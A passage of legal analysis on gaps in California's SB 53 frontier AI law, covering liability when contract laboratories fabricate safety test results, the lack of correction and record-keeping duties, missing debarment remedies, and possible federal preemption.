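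If a contract laboratory invents a result, it's possible that no one is liable under SB 53. The law's ban on false statements covers frontier developers but not the laboratory. A developer can use the good-faith exception if it checked the result with reasonable care and believed it. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, so a laboratory technician who knows the truth has less protection than an employee of the developer. Fraud or employment laws may help, but they don't give the state a new test result.

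SB 53 also doesn't expressly require a developer to correct a published report. A developer that discovers a fabricated result after publication isn't clearly required to tell anyone, unless the matter is also a critical safety incident. The Attorney General might argue that leaving the report on a website repeats the false statement every day. A duty to publish a correction within a fixed time would be clearer and would give an honest developer a simple way to comply.

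SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but it has no general requirement to keep the transcripts and computer records behind a test. A developer could publish an accurate summary, delete everything else and later be unable to prove that the test took place. An investigator would then be in much the same position as the committee that could not classify 17 of the Hamaoka assessments.

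Under California's SB 53, a developer that has paid its penalty can publish a report on its next model the following day. The law doesn't require a senior officer to certify the new report personally, and it doesn't provide for debarment. The Attorney General could obtain some of these safeguards, modeled on the FDA's corrective steps, but only if the developer agreed to them in a settlement or a judge imposed them.

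Congress could replace much of this. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and Barmann noted that as of mid-November 2026 a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress but had not passed. If a federal law kept the ban on false statements but barred states from enforcing their own rules, Congress would need to decide who can demand the logs, who pays for repeat tests and whether the model stays on sale in the meantime.
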